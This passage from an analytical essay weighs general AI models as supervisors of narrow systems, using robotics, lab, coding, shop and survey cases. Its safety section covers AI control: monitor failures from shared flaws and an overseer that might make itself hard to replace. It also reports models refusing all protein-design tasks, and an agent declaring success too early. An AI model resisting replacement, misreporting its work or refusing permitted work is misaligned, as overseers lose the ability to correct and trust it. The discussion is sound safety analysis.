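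*π0.5* (2025), a later system from the same company, weakens the case for a separate supervisor. One model names the next step and then performs it, which worked better than having GPT-4 or even a human expert name the steps. The second-best version moved the robot without naming steps first, but it had been trained on examples of named steps. A system can apparently learn to do much of a supervisor's work during training, though this may be harder when users change their minds halfway through, as they did in the *Hi Robot* tests.

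Figure's humanoid robots have returned to something like the three-layer design. According to eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy*, the top layer interprets commands such as "carry the bowls to the counter" and puts behaviours in order. The middle layer turns them into movements 200 times a second. The bottom layer replaced more than 109,000 lines of code. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without human help. This is a company demonstration of one task, and it doesn't show how much the top layer contributed.

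### Whose work the general models take over

| Case | Top automated layer | Its functions | Who handles new exceptions | What was measured, and by whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory under ISA-95 | Business planning software | Assigning, combining, monitoring | Operators, engineers and planners | Nothing; it is a standard |
| Amazon warehouse | Central coordinator | Assigning, monitoring | Staff | Prediction accuracy and travel time, by the company |
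| Waymo car | Driving software | Monitoring, escalating | Remote agents | Staffing, by the company; one error, by a federal agency |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | General vision-language model | All except combining reports | The same model, by replanning | Task progress and failures, by the developer |
| Hi Robot | Small trained vision-language model | Decomposing, assigning, exceptions | The same model, with corrections from the user | Accuracy and progress, by a blind evaluator in the developer's study |
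| Helix 02 | Language and scene model | Decomposing, assigning | Nobody, in the four-minute demonstration | One completed task, by the company |

In these cases, narrow supervision can coordinate thousands of machines and respond faster than any person if engineers have specified the jobs in advance. General models will be too slow for many of these roles. DeepMind's engineers found that models often take so long to judge whether a step has succeeded that their answer is already out of date.

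But factories and warehouses also make supervision easier. A warehouse robot moves between marked positions on a grid, and a paint recipe specifies every ingredient. Firms have spent a lot of money arranging the work so that narrow controllers can manage it, and they keep people nearby to handle the rest. The success of narrow supervisors in such places is weak evidence that they would succeed in homes, on building sites or anywhere else that a firm can't rearrange.

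General models mostly seem to be taking work from the person above the narrow supervisor. In the *Hi Robot* experiment, the human expert and the upper model did the same job of turning a request into steps. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a version of its upper model that can read the needle on a pressure gauge, which operators do on their rounds. A July version moves closer to the coordinator's job. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents it as a step towards robots that work together, and Google DeepMind (2026) says it can plan tasks lasting several minutes. That is still a small part of the job of a factory scheduler, which plans over days.

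Research robots are a partial exception, because general models also do the work of the old narrow planners. Those planners needed an engineer to describe every action beforehand, while a vision-language model can often work from a sentence. In an existing warehouse, the coordinator already has its list of actions and performs them well. If a general model read the supplier's letter at noon, it would probably take over some of the manager's work and send the existing coordinator a list of items to block.

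## Evidence from software, research and business

General models already direct other systems on real projects in laboratories and software companies. These projects are evidence for or against the need for a general supervisor only if the systems in the lower layer are specialised, rather than copies of one general model with different instructions.

As in the orchestrator experiments, a language-model worker can make up for a vague plan, but a laboratory robot or a routing program cannot. Teams made up of copies of one model therefore provide little evidence about whether specialised systems need a general one above them. They are useful for finding out what supervision adds when the supervisor knows nothing that its workers don't.

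### Designing nanobodies in the Virtual Lab

The Virtual Lab has both general-purpose and narrow subordinates. Researchers at Stanford University and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub San Francisco described it in *Nature* in July 2025. Its agents all run on a large language model but have different roles. A principal investigator leads the team, specialists such as an immunologist contribute ideas, and a critic looks for mistakes. Below these agents are three narrow tools that work only on molecules.

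The project was to redesign nanobodies, tiny proteins that work like antibodies, so that they would attach to new variants of the virus that causes COVID-19. CZ Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* and a commentary by Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, describe a workflow that ran roughly like this:

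1. A researcher poses the question and creates the principal investigator, which assembles the other agents.
2. The agents hold meetings to settle on a strategy. They decide to modify four known nanobodies instead of designing new ones from nothing.
3. ESM, a model of protein sequences, estimates which mutations are plausible in evolutionary terms and likely to leave the protein stable.
4. AlphaFold-Multimer predicts how the best candidates would fit against the virus's spike protein.
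5. Rosetta, a program based on physics, refines the candidates and estimates how tightly they would bind.
6. A weighted formula combines the three results and ranks the candidates. After several cycles, 92 go forward.
7. People make the 92 proteins and test them.

The language model therefore chose the approach and designed the sequence of tools. People chose the problem, gave guidance at key moments and did all the laboratory work. They wrote only about 1% of the words in the conversations, but that is a poor measure of their influence, since choosing a problem takes few words. Kim, Kwon and colleagues add that the quality of the agents' output depends heavily on how people word the agenda.

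Bacteria produced more than 90% of the candidates in soluble form, which suggests that the mutations hadn't spoiled the proteins. Two of the 92 candidates, about 2%, gained new abilities. One bound to the variants JN.1 and KP.3 and still bound strongly to the original strain. The other bound to JN.1, which its parent could not do. The experiments tested binding, so they don't establish that either protein would block an infection or be safe as a drug.

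It is hard to say whether 2% is good, because neither CZ Biohub nor Kim, Kwon and colleagues report how a human team, or a fixed script using the same three tools, would have done. The scientists report that agents with different roles did better than one agent alone. According to the commentary, groups of agents without distinct roles had repetitive debates and often failed to agree on a strategy. These comparisons show the value of dividing roles within the layer made of copies.

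The general model's contribution was also mostly in the second step and in the code that connected the tools. Once a pipeline exists, a conventional program can run steps 3 to 6 on the next variant without further meetings. A warehouse does much the same when it writes a procedure based on its first recall. The Virtual Lab is good evidence that a general model can design a procedure for specialised systems, but weaker evidence that it must keep supervising them afterwards.

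### GPT-5 in charge of laboratory robots

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks kept the general model in charge throughout. They connected GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots run experiments sent as software instructions, with the aim of making cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This process uses a mixture of chemicals and cell contents to make a protein without living cells.

GPT-5 designed a batch of mixtures and sent the designs to the robots. According to R&D World, automated carts handled the liquids, kept the reactions at the right conditions, measured how brightly the protein glowed and returned the data. GPT-5 then analysed the data, formed hypotheses and designed the next batch. ManufacturingTomorrow reports that GPT-5 also had internet access, data analysis software and a preprint about the best existing method. The work took six rounds over six months. OpenAI's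 *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports more than 36,000 different mixtures, or about 6,000 per round.

*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% from the best earlier result, while the amount of protein per litre rose by 27%. The cost per gram is the cost per litre divided by the grams per litre. If both figures describe the same mixture, a litre of it cost 0.60 × 1.27 = 0.76 times as much as before, so the saving came partly from a cheaper mixture and partly from more protein per litre.

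This case passes the sorting test more clearly than the Virtual Lab does, because the robots only carry out instructions. The checking is also strong, since it relied on instruments measuring the protein rather than on GPT-5's assessment of its own designs. But the researchers work for the two companies, and they compare their result with earlier published work, not with another supervisor given the same robots and 36,000 attempts.

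That missing comparison matters because the task suits a narrow supervisor. Statistical programs can use the results of one batch of experiments to choose the next, and the search for a cheap mixture gives them plenty of data and a clear score. Unlike them, GPT-5 can read a preprint and propose an ingredient nobody had put on the list, but the reported savings don't show how much that ability contributed. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* calls the results measurable but the limitations significant.

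### How much a specialist can be told

*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) compares results from BoltzGen, a specialised model that designs proteins to attach to a given target, with and without a language-model agent directing it. Most of this work lacks such a comparison. Without the agent, BoltzGen received only the target's structure, a range of lengths and a fixed list of places to attach. Its designs scored about the same either way.

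The likely explanation is that an agent can pass on its decisions only through the inputs that the specialist accepts. If the agent concludes that a protein should have an unusual property for which BoltzGen has no input, it can't pass that conclusion on. The researchers' own model, Prompteina, accepts requests in plain language, and the same agent got higher scores with it. The researchers had an interest in that result, and the scores came from another model's predictions, not laboratory tests.

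The warehouse's picking controller has the same limitation, since it accepts only an item number and a shelf. A general supervisor can still keep the night lights away from the aerosol cans by choosing a different shelf. If the controller could only start or stop, a three-line program might direct it just as well. A general supervisor is more useful when the systems below it accept a wider range of requests.

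The program Rosetta can model proteins with building blocks outside the standard set of amino acids, which most machine-learning models for protein design can't handle. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026) describes a language-model agent that operates Rosetta and improves its designs over several rounds. On standard proteins, the agent matched specialised models and human experts. It performed comparably with the non-standard building blocks, where the specialised models fail.

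Besides general knowledge, the language model needed a structured environment that engineers had built around Rosetta. With instructions alone, it often failed to produce commands that the program could run. Similarly, DeepMind's robots worked better under a planner with extra training in physical space.

Other general models still direct such tools unevenly. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 leading models on protein design work with tools such as AlphaFold3. Seven refused every task, because the same methods could help someone design a harmful protein. The other eight varied widely and were inconsistent at planning, forming a strategy and combining biological knowledge with the tools. The two best, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer the newest models, so current ones may plan better. A fixed script has the opposite weakness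 to the seven that refused, since it would run any design, including a harmful one.

### What fifteen times the tokens buys

The remaining cases have general models in both layers. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product that answers research questions by searching the web and other sources. A lead agent plans the research and gives parts of it to subagents, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then decides whether it needs another round of searching. When the search ends, a separate agent matches each claim to its source.

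A system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent could divide this work among subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used far more computation, which Anthropic measures in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. A single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team uses about 15 times as many, or roughly 3.75 times as many as a single agent. If those averages held on the internal test, the team got 1.9 times the score with 3.75 times the tokens, so its score per token was about half the single agent's.

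In Anthropic's analysis of a different test, in which agents look for obscure facts online, the number of tokens used accounted for 80% of the variation in performance. This suggests that most of the gain comes from using more tokens, and that a lead agent may be valuable mainly because it lets a system use more of them usefully. To find out what else a lead agent adds, Anthropic would have to give the single agent the same token limit, as Kim, Gu and colleagues did in their controlled comparison.

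Delegation also needed a lot of human help. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent told its subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage, one studied the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic's engineers responded with detailed guidance, and each subagent now gets an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits. Under this guidance, finding a simple fact takes one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, while complex research may use more than ten subagents. These rules are crude, and a short program could apply them once something had judged how hard the question was.

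The lead agent did very little monitoring in the version Anthropic described. It waited for each group of subagents to finish and could not redirect them while they worked.

### Flat and layered teams at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes programming software, tried several arrangements on one large project. Its agents were to build a web browser from scratch. In January 2026, Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, described hundreds of agents that wrote over a million lines of code in about a week. His follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, explains how the team arrived at its final design:

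| Design | Who divided the work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents with a shared file | Each agent chose its own task | Agents waited for one another and avoided hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The planner, before work began | The slowest worker delayed everyone, and the plan could not adapt |
| One continuous executor with workers | The executor, as it went along | The executor did work itself, stopped agents and declared success too early |
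| Main planner, subplanners and workers | Each planner, for its own part | Work continued for a week with a small, steady rate of errors |

In the flat team, an agent had to lock the shared file before changing it, so that two agents would not claim the same task. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the speed of one to three. Removing the locks reduced the delays, but still no agent took responsibility for the difficult parts of the browser, so agents kept making small, safe changes.

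This is evidence for having a supervisor even when the workers are just as general. In Garicano's model, a manager is useful only for knowing more, but at Cursor the planner was useful because it was responsible for the whole project. However, Lin supports the comparison mostly with observations, and his team kept changing the instructions and the software as well as the structure, so some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

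The third design shows the risk of giving one component every supervisory function. Its executor had to plan, explore, research, assign tasks, check on workers, review and edit code, merge results and decide when the work was finished. In the final design, planners write no code. They hand parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide them further. Each worker sends the planner that requested its task a single report, which includes any concerns and departures from the plan.

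Cursor also removed a component that checked and merged all the workers' changes, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. The workers were able to resolve conflicts between their changes themselves. Requiring every change to be free of errors had also slowed the system, so Lin's team accepted a few errors and suggested a final repair pass before release. Both solutions depend on the workers being general and their mistakes being reversible, so they would not suit the warehouse during a recall.

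Lin found that GPT-5.2 planned a programming project better than GPT-5.1-Codex, which OpenAI had trained specifically for programming. Planning may therefore draw on more general abilities, even in programming. However, GPT-5.2 is also the newer model, GPT-5.1-Codex is still a fairly general language model, and Lin gives no measurements.

People still set the goal. The agents needed no intervention once a run had started, but vague instructions led them to put a lot of work into features that few users need. The structure of the first version of the browser could not support a complete product, which Lin blames on the original specification. Cursor never intended outsiders to use the browser, so the amount of code is weak evidence of the browser's quality.

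### A compiler without an orchestrator

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents had built a 100,000-line compiler with no orchestrator. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a computer can run. This one could build working versions of the Linux operating system for three types of processor. The project took two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6, and it cost just under $20,000.

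Each agent usually picked the next most obvious problem and claimed it by adding a small text file, which served as a lock, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same problem, the software that stores the project's code forced the second to choose another. Locks had failed at Cursor but worked here, possibly because each lock covered a single task and ordinary software enforced it.

Most of the remaining supervision came from automatic tests. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, the work was also easy to divide, because each agent could fix a different one. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, which is one enormous task. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

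Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler that already handles Linux correctly. His test program used GCC for most of the files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the resulting system worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it failed, the program could move some of the suspect files back to GCC and try again. With one bad file among 1,000, halving the suspects each time would find it in about ten rounds. Different agents could then work on bugs in different files. (Some pairs of files failed only in combination and needed a further search.)

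A narrow program therefore took over decomposition, one of the two functions that seemed hardest to give to conventional software in the warehouse. It worked without any knowledge of Linux because it had a correct answer to compare with. Few projects have such an answer. A warehouse facing a new kind of recall, for example, has no earlier, correctly handled recall of that kind to compare with.

Carlini was also a kind of supervisor. He put most of his effort into the tests and the agents' environment, and he wrote new tests when he noticed new kinds of mistake. Near the end, new features often broke old ones, and he could not fully fix several of the remaining limitations. The compiler still relied on GCC for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PC processors, and the code it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off.

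An outside expert examined the code, which is rare among these cases. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, was generally impressed. Lattner also concluded that automating coding makes design and stewardship more important. In this project, a person was largely responsible for both.

### A manager for the shopkeeper

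In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic had a general-purpose AI supervise another general-purpose AI, rather than a specialised one. A Claude model called Claudius ran a small shop for employees in Anthropic's offices. It lost money in the first phase, partly because customers talked it into discounts. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which ran on the same underlying model. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval.

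Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of free items halved. But Cash refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment and approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. On a $10 item, a 20% discount loses the shop $2 and a full refund loses $10, so one extra refund cancels the savings from five avoided discounts. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive.

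Anthropic's explanation is that Cash shared Claudius's blind spots, the problem that Catalini and colleagues expect with AI checkers. The Virtual Lab's critic also had the same abilities as the agents it checked, yet James Zou, one of the project's leaders, called the critic essential and credited it with reducing invented claims. The critic may have worked better because its only job was to find faults, while Cash also had to meet revenue targets and please customers.

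Procedures helped the shop more. Claudius now had to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. The quoted prices rose and the delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. A second worker, which made custom clothing and gifts, also did well, and Anthropic thinks the clear division of roles was part of the reason. Over the same period, the shop got newer models and better records, and customers grew tired of haggling, so it is difficult to say how much each change contributed.

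However, procedures cover only what somebody has thought of. An engineer asked Claudius to lock in January's onion price, and both Claudius and Cash were ready to sign when a member of staff pointed out that a US law from 1958 bans trading in onion futures. A checklist would have caught this only if its author had known about the law. A general model can easily explain the law when asked, but neither AI connected it with the offer. The general-purpose manager therefore failed to handle the exception even though its knowledge was, in principle, broad enough.

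### What companies report

Anthropic, Cursor, OpenAI and Ginkgo were all reporting on their own systems. They chose which projects to describe, and companies seldom publish their failures. Suppose 100 firms try a general supervisor and 20 succeed. If firms publish half of the successes and one in 20 of the failures, readers will find ten successes and four failures. Successes would then make up about 71% of the published cases but only 20% of the attempts. *Project Vend* is a useful exception because Anthropic describes in detail what its manager did badly.

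A survey reduces this problem because it also reaches firms that have no success to publicise. The consulting firm McKinsey questioned 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The survey defines agents as systems built on foundation models that can plan and carry out several steps by themselves. It counts agents that direct other systems together with agents that work alone, so the share using general supervisors must be lower than these figures.

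The financial effects have not grown with adoption. 37% of respondents attributed any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as in 2025. About 6% attributed at least 5% of these earnings to AI and also reported significant value from it. One in five said operating costs, including tokens, had limited their use of AI.

The successful 6% were more than three times as likely as the others to be scaling agents in most parts of the business. They also spent more on AI, and nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. The group had only 92 respondents and the survey was not an experiment, so it can't show whether agents, redesigned work or higher spending raised profits. The answers are also respondents' own estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI.

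Expectations are particularly unreliable evidence. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but a year later only 14% reported that it had. Reports of individual benefit are much more common than reports of profit, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive.

Respondents in retail and consumer goods most often use agents in marketing and sales, while those in advanced manufacturing use them in supply chains, inventory and production. Supply chain management is among the functions where respondents most often report lower costs from AI. However, that result covers all kinds of AI, so it doesn't show whether the savings came from general supervisors or from narrow tools such as sales forecasters.

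## Whether a general supervisor makes the whole system safer

A general supervisor that saves more money than it costs can still be a bad choice if it makes rare, serious harm more likely. It could also be worth having for safety alone if it detects dangers that the rest of the system would miss. Both effects are plausible, and both depend on how wide a range of problems it can handle.

### Ngo's dilemma

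Ngo's main objection to Drexler in *Comments on CAIS* is that powerful services are hard to make safe, while weak ones are hard to combine into a competitive system.

A routing program that can only send robots to shelves can fail in few ways, and engineers can test for most of them. If the program can also order stock, set prices and sign contracts, it can fail in too many ways to test. If a firm instead splits the work among 20 weak services, each 99% reliable, and every job has to pass through all of them, the whole chain succeeds only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). *Maat* (2026), which describes a rule-based checker for handoffs between AI agents, treats this kind of calculation as only a rough guide, because later agents build on earlier errors and can make them worse.

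Ngo offers the dilemma as a summary and does not prove it. Services could be both safe enough and strong enough at some level of power, and that level might differ between industries.

He worries most about the overseer, which needs broad knowledge to combine the other services, partly because its episodes are long. A supervisor scored in training on a year's results could gain from steps in January that pay off in December, which might include making itself hard to replace. Planning ability and knowledge of the world would help it find such steps.

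The overseer would also have the means to pursue its own goals. It is useful only if it can combine modules to do most complex tasks, and if it can do that, it can probably combine them for its own purposes too. A badly directed overseer could do more with better modules.

This argument applies only if the overseer is goal-directed, because breadth makes a goal-directed system more dangerous but doesn't give a system goals. Ngo also grants that a superintelligence made of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent. He doubts this advantage would last, because he expects unified agents to overtake the services eventually and doesn't think the world can rely on global coordination to stop people from building them.

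### Drexler's open agency model

Drexler has proposed a design, which he calls an open agency, that keeps the overseer's dangerous features separate. He contrasts it with a unitary agent, which has its own goals, makes plans that may be secret and carries them out. An open agency divides the work among planners, critics, people who choose, systems that act, and monitors, much as his *Framework for a Hypercapable World* does. A goal is a prompt that someone gives to the planners, and the systems that act take small steps, with budgets and schedules.

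Drexler's roles don't correspond exactly to the five supervisory functions, but the recall could work like this:

| Function | Who performs it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposing the goal | Several planners and critics, then a person | Three models each list the jobs, and the manager picks a list |
| Assigning the parts | A project manager, within the chosen plan | The routing program gets three aisles for two hours |
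| Monitoring | Monitors independent of the planners and workers | A scale at the dock weighs every box |
| Combining results | A separate reporting system | The report shows two missing night lights |
| Handling exceptions | Monitors, then planners, then a person | The manager chooses a new plan for the truck that has left |

No single component combines a long-term goal, a plan for reaching it and the means to carry it out. If a planner had its own goal, it could pursue that goal only through a plan that the critics and the manager would read first.

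Drexler stresses that he is dividing roles, not competence, so an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles. The open agency therefore doesn't support the case for narrow coordinators. It offers a way around both Ngo's dilemma and Soares's by limiting a powerful system's role. Drexler accepts that single agents may be efficient and harmless for narrow tasks that need fast decisions, such as driving. He also accepts that people would still have to guard against dangerous agents elsewhere, which may take coordination they can't easily achieve.

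### Where the division can fail

One reader of *The Open Agency Model* objected that choosing between plans gives people little influence over what the plans contain. Picking one plan out of four billion, far more than anyone could read, conveys only 32 bits, about as much as four typed letters. A manager who picks one plan out of three conveys 1.6 bits, and the planner determines everything else. The reader suggested having the planner produce two plans at a time and improve them after each comparison. A manager with time to read 20 plans would convey 4.3 bits by picking the best one, but 10 bits by comparing them in ten pairs.

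However, the amount of information a supervisor conveys is an imperfect measure of its control. A supervisor that rejects every plan conveys very little information but stops all the bad ones. The objection is most serious when a harmful plan looks just like a good one.

Another reader argued that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, since companies full of decent people sometimes do harm. The reader also pointed out that these protections aren't unique to an open agency, because developers could give a unitary agent a budget and make it write out its plans. A planner can also write a readable plan and still be hiding something. The reader expected an open agency to become much the same as a unified AI with several components as tasks become too difficult for humans to supervise. The safety of Drexler's design therefore depends heavily on people choosing the strategy.

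Every division also creates a handoff. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises an analysis of seven frameworks for teams of AI agents on more than 200 tasks. About 42% of failures came from the specification or design, such as unclear roles, and about 37% from misalignment between agents, such as lost context or conflicting assumptions. An open agency has more handoffs than a single orchestrator, so it has more places where such failures can occur. A more general supervisor might not help much. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that engineers at GitHub blame missing structure, rather than the models' abilities, for unreliable plain-language handoffs.

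Hierarchies can also be more vulnerable than flat teams to faulty messages between agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with 29,000 runs in which researchers introduced faults into these messages. Flat teams completed 53% of their tasks, while hierarchical and sequential teams completed about 3%. In a flat team, the correct information could still arrive by another route.

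This seems to conflict with Kim, Gu and colleagues' finding that orchestrated teams amplify errors much less than independent agents do. But a supervisor can catch a mistake in a worker's report only if the report reaches it intact. Similarly, if the message telling the picking controller to block night lights loses a digit, the controller will block the wrong item, however capable the supervisor is. As a precaution, the warehouse could also send the same list directly to the packing station, which would be easy and would not require general-purpose AI.

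### Harm that a narrow check misses

A broad supervisor should be most useful when every step looks correct by itself. *Maat* can reject only defects that break a rule its designers encoded. The recall plan could send 340 night lights to a shelf beside the aerosol cans. If the shelf is free, the weight is within the limit and the item number is valid, a rule-based checker would approve the plan unless somebody had written a rule about fire risk.

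Chip design provides some evidence that breadth helps. Engineers simulate a new design, and an automatic checker called a scoreboard compares its outputs with the expected ones. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a language model searched the records of passed tests for places where the design contradicted its specification. A formal verification tool then checked each finding, restated as a precise claim. Across four components from OpenTitan, an open-source chip project, this method confirmed 41 bugs that the scoreboards had missed. The language model raised no false alarms on the unmodified designs. The researchers probably planted the bugs in modified versions, so the number doesn't show how many bugs real designs contain.

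The general model flagged possible contradictions, and a narrow tool made the final decision about which were real. The weakest step was writing the statement that connected the two. A similar difficulty arises when a general model has to pass its decisions to a specialist that accepts few inputs.

Companies that moderate online content have a similar choice between broad and narrow checkers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a language model that judges whether a piece of content breaks a written policy it is given. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that this works especially well when a harm is new or changing, when the subject is nuanced, or when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier. But OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that narrow classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can perform better.

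A general supervisor's breadth helps with harms that have few precedents, while a narrow checker can be better at familiar ones. Even for unfamiliar harms, breadth only improves the odds of catching them. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored only 46.3% on OpenAI's test with several policies, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5. Training for the job therefore helped more than GPT-5's greater size.

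### When the supervisor and the worker share a flaw

Simple numbers show how much the shared blind spots that worry Catalini and colleagues can matter. Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of faults. If they fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of faults. If they always miss the same ones, both miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. For cases in between, with a correlation of r between their errors, the share that both miss is

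0.01 + 0.09r

Barnett gives a reason to expect some correlation between failures. If most AI systems are modified versions of a few foundation models, a problem in one base model can carry over to every system built from it, including both a supervisor and the systems below it. He adds that a small number of developers would be easier to control, which he thinks might roughly cancel out this risk.

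Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between language models acting as judges, which had to pick the better of two responses. The last column below applies their correlations to the invented checks that each miss 10% of faults:

| Pair of judges | Correlation of errors | Faults both would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 0 | 1.0% |
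| A leading model and a small open-weight one | 0.07 | 1.6% |
| Small open-weight judges | 0.21 | 2.9% |
| Leading models from different companies | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| Any two of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on average | 0.56 | 6.0% |

A supervisor from a different company is not necessarily more independent. Three judges from Google's Gemini family had an average correlation of 0.40, about the same as leading models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth as

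n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is their average correlation. Ten small judges with a correlation of 0.21 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. The three leading models, each right 91–93% of the time, are worth only 1.4.

A checker that makes different mistakes is useful only if it doesn't make too many. Adding weaker judges to the panel made it more independent but not always more accurate. On a general test, a majority vote of six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a safety test, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

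Wrong official answers in the tests might explain part of the overlap between the best models. Suppose 4% of a test's official answers are wrong and two judges independently make mistakes on 4% of the questions. Each would appear to be right about 92% of the time, and their apparent errors would correlate at 0.46, because both would usually disagree with the same wrong official answers. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the official answers barely affected the correlation among the ten small judges. This is only partly reassuring, because those judges make so many mistakes of their own that a few wrong official answers matter less.

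Other measurements gave similar results, though. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs.

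The same study found that a model acting as judge overrates models that are less accurate than itself and underrates those that are more accurate. It can't reward a correct answer to a question it would have got wrong. This is a problem for layered automation, because specialised systems are often more accurate at their own task than the supervisor. A general supervisor might reject a specialist's best protein design, or accept a bad one, because it is less accurate about protein designs than the specialist.

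Similarity between a judge and the model it assesses also distorts the judge's assessments. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a 72B Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, but only 67% of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model did better, getting 51% correct against the small Qwen model's 41%. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that checking helps most when the checker comes from a different family. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family.

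Using two copies of one model appears particularly risky. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 two-agent handoffs and scored them with fixed rules. When at least one of two copies failed, both failed 90% of the time. Some joint failures may have occurred because the second agent received flawed work from the first. But using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap in failures, so sharing a model was part of the cause. Choosing a model from another vendor did not reduce the overlap significantly further.

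A shared flaw can make a capable checker worse than a simple one. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) expresses this with a short formula. If a checker would normally catch a share q of failures, and it shares the cause of a failure with probability ρ, it actually catches

q(1 − ρ)

Suppose a worker fails 100 times. A general checker would normally catch 90% of the failures, but it shares the causes of half of them and misses that half, so it catches 45. A narrow checker that catches only 60% but shares none of the causes catches 60. The general checker catches more only if it shares the causes of less than a third of the failures. If the firm uses both, and the narrow checker catches 60% of the 55 failures that the general checker misses, together they catch 78.

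This argument is stronger against using a language model to supervise another language model than against using one to supervise specialised systems. The warehouse's routing program isn't built on a foundation model, so there is less reason to expect it to fail in the same cases as its supervisor. The experiments above all compare language models with one another, so they don't show how small the overlap in failures would be.

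Narrow checkers can also inherit a general model's flaws. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that language models increasingly write the code for such checkers. A model that overlooks a case may then write both a program that omits it and a test that doesn't look for it. If a model wrote storage rules for the warehouse that didn't account for fire, the rule-based checker would approve the shelf beside the aerosol cans every time. A firm therefore gains little independence by replacing a general supervisor with narrow checks if the same model writes them.

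### General capability without a general supervisor

A firm could try to avoid the danger of a powerful overseer by going without one and letting its systems deal with one another directly. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, that general capability could still arise from a network of individually limited agents. They call this patchwork AGI.

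Their example is a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the revenue figures, and a third runs code to find trends. An orchestrator combines the results into a report that none of the agents could have produced alone. The researchers think a network might eventually do without the orchestrator, because agents could find one another through directories and borrow or buy the skills they lack. People might also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for a collective that sets its own objectives.

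People might not recognise such a system at first, because developers usually test one model at a time. General capability could build up gradually, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better way to distribute tasks. Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for tasks that a group of agents can routinely do but no single member can do alone, and for clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a gap between verifying each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system.

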